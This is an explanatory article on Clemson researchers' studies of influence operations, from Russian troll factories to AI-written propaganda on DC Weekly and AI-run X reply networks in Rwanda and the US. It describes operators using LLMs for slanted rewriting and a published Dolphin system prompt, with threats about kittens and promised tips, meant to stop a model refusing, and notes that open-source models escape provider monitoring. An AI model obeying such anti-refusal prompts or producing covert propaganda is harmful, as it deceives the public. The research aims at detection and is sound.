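# Patrick Warren on what generative AI has changed in disinformation

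## Warren and Linvill's work on influence operations before generative AI, 2017 to 2022

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape what people say or think about a subject. Governments run many of them, as do companies and fraudsters. They often rely on disinformation, which the communication scholar Darren Linvill defines as deception spread on purpose for a specific end. Until recently, people had to write nearly all the posts, articles and profiles an operation needs. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, can now write and rewrite them on request. Has generative AI transformed influence operations?

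Patrick Warren is an economist who directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina with Linvill. He argues that new technology, including AI, has made disinformation campaigns faster, larger and cheaper, but that getting real people to spread a false story is still much harder than producing one. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) makes both points about a single Russian campaign, and both rest on what the two men had learned from operations in which people did all the writing.

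### The two researchers and the troll tweets

Warren earned a doctorate in economics at MIT in 2008 and studies how organisations work, including firms, bureaucracies, political parties and armies. He chose that field after the US government's botched response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to Charlotte Magazine's *Clemson Profs Unveil Russian Trolls' Information War, Tweet By Tweet*. Linvill had been studying social media since 2010. The two were friends who played board games every other week, and at a game night over the 2017 holidays they decided to look into Russian trolls.

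The work began after Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published a list of 2,752 Twitter accounts in November 2017. Twitter had tied the accounts to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation in St Petersburg better known as the troll factory. It had already suspended nearly all of them, so searching by account name found almost nothing. But Clemson had a licence for Social Studio, software that businesses use to track mentions of their brands, and Warren and Linvill found that they could recover the missing tweets by searching it for "tweet from" plus an account's name. The resulting collection holds more than 3 million tweets, according to Clemson University's *Media Forensics Hub*.

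The Hub opened in May 2020 with money from the South Carolina Research Authority. Its founders wanted to serve journalists and the public as well as other academics. Clemson News' *Troll Spotting* describes one early product, an online quiz that trains people to tell a troll's account from a real person's. In 2022 the Knight Foundation gave the Hub $3.8 million, which the university matched.

### How the Russian factory worked

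Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, analysed 1,875,029 of the tweets, from 1,311 accounts active between June 2015 and the end of 2017. They left out accounts that posted mostly in Russian or another foreign language. Each researcher read through the accounts and sorted them by content. They separately coded a test sample of 50 accounts, and their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They identified five types of account, and another 178 accounts had tweeted too little to classify.

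| Type | Typical activity | Accounts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | Nativist and populist messages, support for Donald Trump | 617 | 663,740 |
| Left Troll | Messages on race, gender and religion, attacks on Hillary Clinton | 230 | 405,549 |
| News Feed | Links to real local news under names such as @TodayPittsburgh | 54 | 567,846 |
| Hashtag Gamer | Word games on Twitter, some of them political | 110 | 216,895 |
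| Fearmonger | An invented story about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys | 122 | 10,161 |

Linvill and Warren used "troll account" to mean an account run by a person, unlike a bot, which is run by a computer. The tweets show signs of this human staffing. In September 2016 the operators worked on one type of account at a time, moving from Hashtag Gamers to Right Trolls on the 12th and in the opposite order on the 14th. On October 6, the day before WikiLeaks began to release the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, the left and right trolls tweeted heavily for at least 14 hours without a break. Linvill and Warren concluded that the agency treated its accounts as interchangeable parts and moved labour among them as its needs changed. They called the result "industrialized political warfare". In *Troll Factories*, the journal version of the study, Linvill and Warren (2020) extended the period to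 2009–2018 and still found the same five types of account.

Much of the agency's work was building relationships with other users. In *Engaging with others* (2020), Linvill and Warren traced how its accounts dealt with users outside the agency, and found three phases. A new account began by replying to prominent people in the community its operator wanted to join. These replies made up about 15 percent of an average left or right troll's early output and fell below 5 percent over its first thousand tweets. The account then gained followers while splitting its output about evenly between its own material and retweets of outsiders. From the autumn of 2016, the agency used its left and right trolls largely to amplify real Americans. More than 90 percent of the trolls' posts were now retweets of outsiders. They retweeted over 100,000 different accounts in all, most of them fairly small and already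 in agreement with the troll's supposed politics.

The invented identity behind such an account is called a persona, and the best personas took skill to create. In a November 2019 essay for Rolling Stone, Warren and Linvill described two that they attributed to the IRA or its successors. "Tyra Jackson" posted a heartwarming item about a former football player who built houses for single mothers, and almost 290,000 people liked it. "Melanie" wrote for educated, urban, left-wing readers, and her joke about conservative Christians who would disown a child for being a "homo sapiens" drew more than 90,000 retweets. Neither post was a lie of any importance, and Warren and Linvill argued that most disinformation is spin, which works best from an account its readers already like. They argued that Melanie was trying to make her readers feel disgust. Warren put it more strongly in January 2020, in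 a remark that the Information Economy Project's *Troll Hunters* (2020) reprinted: "Destroying empathy is their end goal, and disgust is the mechanism".

This work took a lot of labour. By 2015 the agency employed roughly 1,000 people, as Charlotte Magazine reported, and its suspected successors still kept office hours in 2022, according to a ProPublica story that Raw Story republished. Accounts were free to open, so labour was most likely the main expense, though Warren and Linvill were counting tweets rather than wages. Accounts were also not fully interchangeable, because building a following took work. The agency could replace Melanie within days of a suspension, but the replacement would start without the 20,000 followers that she had, in Warren and Linvill's word, "painstakingly" built.

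Likes and retweets show that the factory's posts spread, but not how much they changed American minds. Charlotte Magazine noted that Warren and Linvill were both careful to say that these measures don't show that anyone voted differently because of a post.

### Flooding, and the choice between promoting and demoting

Chinese operations looked very different from Melanie. In *Understanding the Pro-China Propaganda and Disinformation Tool Set in Xinjiang*, Linvill and Warren (2021) followed the hashtag #Xinjiang, which people used to discuss China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in that region. In October 2021 it appeared in 60,516 tweets. Of these, 3,310 were the first tweet their account had posted, and nearly 40 percent came from accounts with no followers. The suspicious accounts had names ending in strings of digits, wrote poor English, and mostly posted copied material,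 such as videos of cotton fields under hashtags about forced labour.

This is flooding, posting in such volume that a topic or a real person becomes hard to find. It works even if nobody believes or likes the posts. Twitter had suspended about three quarters of the newly created accounts by November 1, but by then they had served their purpose. Linvill and Warren compared the method to jamming a radar screen with noise. Flooding can also be used against individuals. The Tiger's *Clemson professor's research on misinformation featured on CNN* reported that Linvill's team found more than 12,000 tweets attacking Jiayang Fan, a New Yorker journalist who had covered the Hong Kong protests.

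Hundreds of the accounts were older ones with real histories, including that of a bank executive in Monaco. Many of these appeared to have been stolen. They made the operation a little more convincing, and the throwaway accounts liked and retweeted their posts. Still, a campaign of this kind needs a great many accounts and very little writing skill.

*Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) uses an economist's kind of model, built on cases from 2016 to 2022, to explain why one government would cultivate accounts like Melanie while another mass-produced cotton videos. In the model, an operation tries either to promote something, making it more prominent than it would otherwise be, or to demote it. Warren calls that thing the object of influence, which can be an account, a website, a hashtag or a story. The paper deals with the narrower case of a "focal idea", which the operation can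 target directly or through its competitors.

In the model, the prominence of an idea is its share of the total strength of all the ideas on a topic:

z_i = s_i / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N)

Here s_i is the strength of idea i and N is the number of ideas. If three ideas each have a strength of 1, each gets a third of the attention. An operator who doubles the strength of one idea raises its share to 2/4, or one half. Eliminating one of the other two ideas has the same effect on its share. Which route is better depends on the resources each requires, and Linvill and Warren assume that strengthening an idea is usually easier than weakening one.

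The model also lets the operator choose between quantity and quality. As a campaign grows, extra quantity loses its effect faster than extra quality. An operator who wants only a little influence therefore buys simple bots and recycled text, while one who wants a lot pays for human-curated content and original media. The model predicts the greatest effort and the best materials when an operator is promoting an idea it cares about, which fits the Russian personas. It generally predicts less effort and worse materials for demotion, which fits the flooding of #GenocideGames, a hashtag that activists used before the 2022 Beijing Olympics. When a story was too big to drown out, Chinese operators changed the subject. For example, when the virologist Li-Meng Yan alleged that China had made the Covid-19 virus in a laboratory, they attacked her under #StopAsianHate.

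These cases illustrate the model but can't really test it, since Linvill and Warren chose them to motivate it. They said that the details might be rough, and that researchers rarely have the data on who saw what that they would need for a proper estimate. But the model is useful for thinking about AI. The paper lists "AI-generated posts" among the things an operator can buy, along with paid staff and bots for hire, and the model predicts more influence activity if the price of such inputs falls. It has a separate term for how readily an idea responds to that activity, so a dull or implausible story stays hard to promote even when posts are cheap.

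### Faked fact-checks and laundered stories

Russia had such a story to promote in March 2022, when its invasion of Ukraine was going badly. It responded in part by attacking the other side's evidence. Warren came across a video presented as exposing a Ukrainian fake, in which someone had supposedly replaced the Ukrainian flag on a military vehicle with a Z, the Russian war symbol. He had been following footage of the war closely and had never seen the alleged fake. He searched for it and found nothing, then found more videos that purported to expose Ukrainian fakes.

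The Hub and the news organisation ProPublica identified more than a dozen fake fact-check videos, with over a million views on the messaging service Telegram. The best evidence in ProPublica's *In the Ukraine Conflict, Fake Fact-Checks Are Being Used to Spread Disinformation* comes from hidden data in the video files about the clips used to make them. A genuine fact-check would combine two files, the original and the fake. Two of these videos contained the same file twice, and Linvill explained that this meant whoever made the debunking had also made the fake. The researchers ran tests to confirm that duplicated footage leaves this trace. They could not establish who was behind the videos.

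The editing was crude, with a pasted-on letter, a false caption and unconvincing computer-generated flames. Warren said in South Carolina Public Radio's *How Clemson's Media Forensics Hub is spotting faked fact-checks* that viewers were supposed to notice the fakery, because the aim was to make Ukrainian media look like clumsy liars. He told ProPublica that "you don't actually have to convince someone that it's true" because raising doubt is enough. He called the videos effective for that reason, although view counts don't measure how many Russians came to doubt real footage. The makers did not need AI, and better tools might even have made the videos less effective by hiding the fakery.

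On March 1 Channel One, a Russian state broadcaster, showed a screenshot from one of the videos as a warning to inexperienced viewers. This resembles narrative laundering, researchers' term for planting a false story and passing it through other outlets and people until its source is hidden. Linvill and Warren adopted a three-step account of it from earlier authors, who had modelled it on money laundering. Placement is the first posting of the story. Layering moves it to more credible sources. Integration comes when credible, genuine sources endorse it and real users spread it widely.

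Their historical example is the Soviet campaign to blame the United States for AIDS. In 1983 an Indian newspaper set up by the KGB printed a letter, supposedly from a respected American scientist, claiming that the virus came from a US Army laboratory in Maryland. Later KGB efforts cited the letter as their source. In a 2006 study as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS had come from a government laboratory, though a survey can't show how many of them believed it because of the KGB. Linvill and Warren considered the second step, layering, far harder and more important than the first, placement. They made this judgement about a modern campaign that used DC Weekly, a Russia-linked website posing as a Washington news outlet, but it fits the Soviet case too.

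### Remarks on bots and AI before 2023

Between 2018 and 2022 Warren and Linvill said little about automation, and mostly discussed how to recognise it. Their 2018 paper distinguished human-run trolls from computer-run bots. In a 2019 essay they asked readers not to call a stranger a Russian bot merely for disagreeing with them. In 2020 they suggested in *Engaging with others* that machine learning might help to catch coordinated accounts, since real people seldom go through such regular phases of replying, growing and amplifying. Their recorded comments on AI as a way of producing disinformation, including deepfakes, begin in 2023.

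## A Russian news site that switched to AI in 2023

Other researchers had forecast AI's effects before Warren and Linvill began writing about it. In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which built on a 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They predicted that LLMs would make propaganda cheaper to write, so more groups would use it and existing campaigns would grow. They also expected campaigns to become harder to find, because investigators had often caught them by searching for identical text across accounts, and an LLM can word every post differently.

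They were highly confident that LLMs would be useful to propagandists, but much less sure how. One use they suggested was summarising other people's articles with a political slant, and a Russian website was doing almost exactly that before the end of the year.

### When AI is cheaper than a writer

The LLMs of 2023 produced many unusable drafts, so a careful operator needed someone to check them. AI saves money only if generating and checking enough drafts to get a good one costs less than writing the post by hand. Micah Musser, who also worked on the January forecast, turned this into a model. In Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, AI is the cheaper option when

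(w / (αL) + c) / p < w / L

Here w is a worker's hourly wage, L is the number of posts the worker can write in an hour, c is the computing cost of each draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. The worker can prompt for and check drafts α times as fast as writing posts. Computing is cheap compared with labour, so the condition is close to α > 1/p, which means the speed-up must exceed the average number of drafts needed to get one usable post.

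Suppose a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, so each post costs 40 cents. If checking an AI draft is six times as fast as writing a post, the worker can check 90 drafts an hour, and each draft costs about 6.7 cents in labour and 1 cent in computing. If half the drafts are usable, a finished post costs about 15 cents, less than half the cost of a handwritten one. If only one in ten is usable, a finished post costs about 77 cents, and the operator should keep having the worker write the posts.

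These numbers are near the middle of the ranges that Musser took from job advertisements and press reports on Russian troll operations, and from studies of programmers using AI. Musser ran the model on 10,000 random combinations of values from those ranges. On average, AI broke even when 25 percent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 51 percent. With 75 percent usable, an operator would save about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

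The model covers only the cost of writing, mainly of short posts. Musser noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts may cost more than writing its content. So even cutting content costs by two thirds could reduce the campaign's total cost only slightly.

### From YouTube to DC Weekly

Linvill and Warren found their first detailed case of AI in an influence operation while tracing a false story about Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. According to the story, she spent $1.1 million at Cartier while visiting New York with her husband in September 2023.

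The story began on September 30 with a video on a YouTube account created in 2020 that had no other posts. A woman presented herself as a former Cartier intern, claimed that Zelenska had got her fired, and showed a receipt. On October 2 NetAfrique, a news site in Burkina Faso, ran the story, and at least four other African sites followed within hours. Their only evidence was the video. The Nation, a Nigerian site, listed the story with its "sponsored content", which suggests that someone had paid for it. Readers who followed a social media link would not have seen that label. Linvill told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that paying non-Western outlets to run a story is one way to hide its source.

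On October 3, DC Weekly, the fake, right-leaning Washington news site, published the story under the byline of "Jessica Devlin", an invented journalist whose photograph showed the real writer Judy Batalion. The same day, an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty accounts, began pushing The Nation's version in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of them, Lord Bebo, posted a thread about it the next day that got nearly 750,000 views. More than three dozen Russian news outlets also ran the story, and X users shared it in English well over 20,000 times. By October 7, the Italian news site Open had shown that the woman in the video was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.

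Linvill and Warren thought it impossible to measure with confidence how much DC Weekly added to the spread of any story. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska's $1.1m Cartier haul* credited the site with adding to the Cartier story's credibility, and Linvill and Warren found no other outlet carrying that story that seemed to be aimed at Americans. But Woke Martin, the Russian outlets and the Russian embassy in London all pointed to The Nation rather than DC Weekly.

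They found at least eleven more false stories that had taken much the same route through DC Weekly. Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, call the campaign Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for it.

AI had little visible part in spreading the Cartier story. A real woman appeared in the video, at least one outlet seems to have taken payment, and influencers supplied much of the audience. DC Weekly used AI elsewhere on the site, to rewrite the ordinary news that made it look real.

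### What the prompt leaks revealed

DC Weekly had been copying other outlets' stories since April 2021. At that time, it shared an internet address with several sites linked to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who had fled to Russia in 2016. For more than a year it published about 400 stories a week, mostly taken from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. It changed little except the name of the source, apparently by automatic find-and-replace. This produced phrases such as "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft", although Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit.

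On September 20, 2023, the site began publishing a new kind of story. It soon ran more than 100 a day, averaging about 200 words, and their exact wording appeared nowhere else. Yet most had the same pictures as a very similar Fox News story from the same day. Linvill and Warren suspected that an LLM was rewriting Fox News. Prompt leaks, in which an LLM's instructions or notes to its user are published by mistake, proved it. One article from the first day ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Another, about an execution in Florida, ended with a statement that it did not mention Fox News, "as per the given instructions". Linvill and Warren estimated that fewer than 1 percent of the stories contained such a leak.

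The leaks also exposed the slant the operator wanted. The instructions told the model to take a cynical tone and criticize US support for Ukraine. It was to portray Republicans, Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis favorably, and to portray Democrats, Joe Biden, big corporations and drug companies unfavorably. The model often followed these instructions where they made no sense, so dozens of stories about the Israel-Hamas war included cynical remarks about corporations or the drug industry. On the first day, it turned a report on a memorial ceremony into "Reflecting on 9/11: Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". At least once, it left out the bias and added a note to the article saying so.

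Three other leaks each included a score of 75 for the article's importance. One included an explanation that a story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency could affect public trust in government. Linvill and Warren concluded that AI was also helping to choose the stories. That seems likely, since scoring would help to filter out items of interest only to Fox News viewers. But all three scores come from published articles, so they don't show what score would have ruled an article out, or whether a person made the final decision.

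### What the operator gained

DC Weekly does not fit the cost model very well, because it had been copying its articles rather than paying people to write them. Copying is cheaper than rewriting with an LLM, so AI may well have made each article slightly more expensive. But it gave the operator text that was hard to trace and had the desired slant, and it let the operator use new sources. A copied Fox News story would have lacked the hostility to Ukraine's backers, and a Russian story would have needed translating for American readers. Musser had similarly noted that campaigns already relying on heavy automation would probably save less money by using LLMs than campaigns with human writers would, but would greatly improve the quality of their posts.

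The bigger saving was probably in setting up the outlet. Linvill and Warren judged that DC Weekly certainly cost little compared with a real newspaper of the kind the KGB set up in India. AI was only part of the reason, since the site's professional look came from a ready-made WordPress design and its logo was a stock image of the Capitol with the name on top. In Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'*, Warren said that people could no longer tell a fake news outlet by its look and feel. Linvill thought the new tools made everything "faster, easier, cheaper and probably more effective".

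At least the speed is easy to confirm. Columbia Journalism Review's *Russian disinformation networks ramp up attacks on European elections* described two French sites linked to the same network. Both went up less than two weeks after President Macron called a surprise election in 2024.

### Measuring the change

Linvill and Warren studied DC Weekly again with the political scientist Morgan Wack and their Clemson colleague Carl Ehrett. In *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), they treated the site's switch to AI as a natural experiment. They had downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure in December 2023, and they used the 22,889 articles published from April to November to compare its output before and after the switch.

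After September 20, daily output was 2.4 times what it had been in the earlier months. Wack and colleagues took that baseline from before a sharp slowdown in the two months leading up to the switch. Comparing against those two months would have made the increase look larger. A statistical test also showed a significant, sudden jump in weekly output at the switch.

They then asked whether the articles had become more varied. A computer program sorted the text into 28 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each topic. From these shares they calculated entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread over a set of categories:

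H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_28 log p_28)

Here p_i is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and an article split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The average rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, though Wack and colleagues call the later figure "almost twice" the earlier one. They also found higher entropy after the switch when they used other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48.

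This is weaker evidence than it seems that the site's coverage broadened. The calculation measures how many topics each article mixes, then averages the results. A site that published single-topic articles on hundreds of subjects would score 0. An LLM that adds a mention of the drug industry to a story about Gaza could raise the score without broadening the site's coverage.

The site's new sources, which included Fox News and Russian state media, are more direct evidence of the change. A second program rated how strongly each article matched a topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the average for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. International news also rose, while US domestic news fell. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage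 of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operator intended this shift or the new method caused it by accident.

The last test was whether readers would notice a drop in quality. Wack and colleagues picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and analysed the responses of 880 American adults. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the website. They agreed more with the claim after reading than before, whichever period the article came from. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings for the two periods differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513).

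Wack told Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, that this had been a surprise, because one might expect a site publishing so many more articles to produce sloppier ones. The comparison was also tougher on the AI rewrites than the phrase "before AI" suggests, since the older articles were copied from RT, The Gateway Pundit and similar outlets. The finding agrees with an older experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, who surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Agreement with propaganda claims was 24.4 percent among people shown no article, 43.5 percent after a GPT-3 article and 47.4 percent after the original propaganda.

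### How much of this was due to AI?

The evidence that AI changed the text is very strong, but it is harder to show that AI caused the rise in output. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that this is one site with one switch, and that other things may have changed at the same time. Their test for a jump can show that output rose when the site adopted AI, but it can't rule out the effect of other changes the operator made that week.

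The slump makes this a real worry. Perhaps the operator let the site idle while preparing the AI system, in which case the switch explains both the slump and the recovery. But new money, new staff or new orders could have produced the same pattern. The site's purpose may also have been changing. The earliest of the twelve laundered stories that Linvill and Warren list appeared on August 31, three weeks before the switch. An operator who had just started planting false stories would have had a new reason to surround them with plenty of ordinary news, whatever it cost to produce.

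The earlier period was also not entirely free of AI, since Linvill and Warren had found signs of AI translation on the site as early as May 2023. A few early translations would not explain a jump in September, but they make the comparison between the two periods less exact.

AI still seems the most likely reason the site could publish so much more. Wack and colleagues point out that its old sources offered a limited number of articles on a limited range of topics, and AI let it take stories from outlets that did not share its slant. This explanation rests on the supply of usable stories rather than on cost. Nobody outside the operation knows what DC Weekly spent before or after the switch, so the study's results are consistent with the forecast that AI would make campaigns cheaper but can't confirm it.

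The survey is limited in a different way because it shows what might happen once someone opens an article, not how many people would open one. Researchers gave participants the articles to read, whereas DC Weekly had to attract its own readers and didn't even have a social media account.

The planted stories suggest that this second problem remained. Linvill and Warren counted more than 40,000 English-language posts about the August 31 story, which falsely claimed that Prince Andrew had abused children in Ukraine. That story did at least as well as most of those planted after the switch. A November story that linked the killer of two Swedish football fans to Ukraine's Azov unit got only a few dozen posts. These are minimum counts, and twelve stories are too few for a proper comparison, but a busier website did not guarantee an audience. Linvill told ICIJ he thought that generative AI had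 sharply lowered the cost of starting such campaigns, but that they rarely reached the point where genuine voices took up the story.

Warren, Wack, Ehrett and Linvill concluded that their results "reiterate the need for immediate action" against AI-assisted propaganda. The warning is reasonable because a working Russian operation had adopted a commercial LLM and survey readers found its articles no less credible. But the study did not measure harm to the public or test any remedy, so it gives little guidance on how urgent the problem is or what to do about it. Wack told Dolan that the results do not carry over to other campaigns, but also suspected that this one understates what AI can do.

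They mostly proposed more research, including on how to stop propagandists from using open-source models. Musser's calculations suggest this will be difficult. A company such as OpenAI can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers. If a freely available model works 90 percent as well as the company's, and both produce usable text more than half the time, even ideal monitoring of the company's model would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts.

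## AI-run accounts in the 2024 election cycle and how they were detected

DC Weekly used AI to fill a website that readers had to find for themselves. In 2024 Warren and Linvill documented two campaigns that put AI-written posts into other people's conversations on X. One supported the government of Rwanda, and the other supported Republican candidates in the United States. The report on the Rwandan campaign came out on June 20. Eight days later Warren and Linvill answered questions on CXOTalk, a live programme about business and technology. The episode, *How AI-Driven Disinformation Works (and How to Stop It)*, is the fullest statement of what each of them thought about AI at the time.

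### What each man expected

Warren thought technology had made campaigns much faster. The Soviet AIDS story took years to get from its first placement into popular discussion, while the Russians behind DC Weekly pushed 38 stories in six months and could get one into circulation within weeks. He credited "various technologies" for this, only some of them AI. He also thought AI allowed narrower targeting, because an operator can send two people the same message in different words, each version written to appeal to its reader.

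Warren ranked the spread of AI tools as the top trend. At first he had seen only state actors using AI, but by June 2024 he thought every disinformation actor he had come across was using LLMs, including small-time fraudsters. He called disinformation "basically turnkey for any motivated actor", even one with little technical skill. This made him particularly nervous about the autumn, when he expected many non-state actors to operate in ways he had not seen even in 2022.

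Linvill put less weight on what AI had added. Platforms make accounts easy to open because they want new users, and China, Russia and Venezuela had been creating them by the thousand. An operator lost almost nothing if a platform suspended many of these. He agreed that AI was very good at scaling up messages, but he described the output as "lots of relatively low-quality content" and thought it could not yet produce high-quality fake people. Cheap fakes worried him more. These are real recordings edited to mislead, such as a clip in which an elderly candidate seems to wander off because the editor has cut the handshake he was walking towards. Such a clip costs little to make and tells viewers something they already want to believe. It also rarely breaks a platform's rules, since a platform can hardly require people to show the rest of a video.

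The two views are compatible, because Warren was mainly discussing who can run a campaign and Linvill how good its material is. Even a tool that produces mediocre posts can let people run campaigns when they could not have produced any posts before.

### Real accounts with ChatGPT's words in Rwanda

At the end of May 2024, a group of news outlets published "Rwanda Classified", an investigation into the suspicious death of John Williams Ntwali, a Rwandan journalist who had criticised the government. In *Old Despots, New Tricks*, Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 464 X accounts that flooded discussion of the investigation with posts favourable to President Paul Kagame, who was seeking re-election in July. These accounts had posted more than 650,000 messages since January, or about 1,400 each.

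Fifty-two percent of this material was about the war in eastern Congo, where UN experts had found Rwandan soldiers fighting alongside the M23 rebels. Another 16 percent attacked Kagame's critics, and the rest celebrated his achievements, according to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024). The hashtag #DisarmFDLR, named after a mainly Hutu militia in Congo, appeared in over 145,000 posts. Some posts changed the subject to Arsenal and the other football clubs that Rwanda sponsors.

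Wack explained in *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (The Conversation, 2024) that this network, unlike most earlier ones in the region, rarely copied text word for word. Its members had ChatGPT write posts on similar themes and published them with a range of hashtags. One member carelessly published a ChatGPT reply that began "Sure, here are 50 content ideas" and later mentioned thanking the ruling party.

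The accounts themselves were harder to detect. Linvill told CXOTalk that the campaign had borrowed real people's accounts, which looked very different from one another and posted other content at weekends. Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) reported that most of the coordinated messages went out in normal working hours, and took this as a sign that people were posting them during their day jobs. A troll factory could keep the same hours, so the unrelated weekend posts are better evidence that the accounts belonged to real people. The campaign already had people to post the messages and needed AI only to write them.

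OpenAI followed up the report and banned a set of ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda. Some of the X accounts that published their output had posted hundreds of tweets an hour. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) found no post with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, though low engagement is a poor measure of flooding. One of the campaign's hashtags reached the top ten trends in Rwanda at times, but other people were using the same hashtags.

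### "Digital yard signs" in the United States

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), published on September 30, described the American network as at least 686 accounts on X with invented conservative personas, which had posted over 130,000 times since January 23. Each account had a European-sounding first and last name. The profile pictures included Donald Trump, traditional families, Christian symbols, soldiers and simple cartoons, and the few biographies included lines like "Girl Mom :)" and "Christ is King!". The banner image often matched the profile picture so well that Linvill and Warren concluded a person had made at least some of the design choices.

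The accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of whom seemed to be fake. To reach real users, the network posted only replies, which appear under other people's posts and are seen by some of their readers even if the replying account has no audience. LLMs are well suited to this because each reply has to address the subject of the original post. The accounts never answered anyone who wrote back. They also replied to posts about football, hockey, basketball and baseball, probably to look like ordinary users.

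| Target | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Presidential race | Supported Trump and attacked Joe Biden, then Kamala Harris, with over 1,000 replies on several days after late June |
| Ohio Republican Senate primary, March | Backed Frank LaRose against Bernie Moreno, who won, in over 1,200 posts |
| Arizona Republican House primary, July | Backed Blake Masters against Abraham Hamadeh, who won, in over 2,800 posts |
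| Senate races in Pennsylvania, Montana and Ohio | Attacked the Democrats for short periods in May and June |
| Senate race in Wisconsin | Attacked the Democrat, Tammy Baldwin, for most of the campaign |
| World Health Organization pandemic treaty | Opposed it in May |
| North Carolina voter identification law | Supported it in three separate bursts |

By mid-September these posts had together received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or roughly one like for every 40 posts. A single tweet from "Tyra Jackson", the Russian persona of 2019, had drawn more than 90 times as many likes. But a typical reply got several dozen views, and Linvill and Warren thought these added up. They compared the replies to yard signs, which rarely persuade anyone by argument but make a candidate look popular. In *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, Collier reported that a spokesperson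 for Hamadeh's campaign told NBC News that critical messages poured in whenever the candidate posted on X, and that the campaign didn't know whom to tell.

The best clue to who ran the accounts is their choice of targets. A foreign government has reasons to care who becomes president, but much less reason to take sides in a Republican primary for one House seat in Arizona or to defend a North Carolina voting law. Linvill told Collier that, for this reason, the operator was "most likely a domestic actor". The report called a domestic campaign "possible, if not likely", which is a little more cautious.

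Linvill and Warren also thought it highly unlikely that a lone enthusiast was responsible, given the number of accounts, their careful design and the expertise involved. This inference is weaker. If anyone can set up such a network with ready-made tools, as Warren's own remark about turnkey disinformation suggests, hundreds of accounts no longer point to an organisation. The researcher Elise Thomas found a different pro-Trump network that autumn and thought it could "easily be the work of just one person", according to DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024). She expected AI to make it much harder to tell who was behind a campaign.

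### How the American network gave itself away

On May 7 one of the accounts replied to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, introduced itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI, and offered to help with any questions. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI could no longer see the network's activity, but the posts still showed signs of AI authorship. Dolphin often signed them and added notes confirming that it had followed instructions, such as not mentioning gambling or Israel.

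In one of the strangest leaks, a post explained that obeying the user would keep any kittens from harm and earn "both you and your mother" a $2,000 tip. Linvill and Warren traced this to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published the prompt on his blog as a way to stop the model from refusing requests. It includes a warning that a kitten will die each time the model resists. The operator had apparently copied this public prompt, which fits Warren's claim that such a campaign now takes little skill.

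Leaks expose only the accounts that make them, so the Clemson team looked for the rest by comparing accounts' metadata, what they wrote and whom they replied to. The team found that some repeatedly attacked the same people together. Kai-Cheng Yang, a Northeastern University researcher who reviewed the findings for NBC News, noticed that the accounts often made up hashtags. One used #VoteFrankLaRose, which a search found in only one other tweet, from 2018.

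### Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

Warren believed that for every advantage AI gives an attacker there is "a mirrored advantage" for the defender. His main example was rewording. In an earlier case he described, someone created hundreds of fake accounts to hide a real person's account, and probably used ChatGPT to vary the fake accounts' posts. He compared the varied text to chaff, the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar.

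A defender can use an LLM to reverse the process by reducing every post to its basic message. Suppose one account writes that Rwanda's roads have never been better and another that villages finally have clinics, thanks to Kagame. Both posts reduce to the claim that his government has improved people's lives. The investigator then groups the accounts that keep pushing the same set of claims. Warren thought this would also have worked on the old troll factories, whose hired writers reworded messages by hand and would have been very difficult to catch. An LLM could also detect the slant in a site like DC Weekly without prompt leaks, a job he said would once have taken hundreds of hours.

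OpenAI's experience in Rwanda somewhat supports this. A short text on a narrow theme can use only so many synonyms and sentence structures, so the more versions an operator generates, the more they resemble one another.

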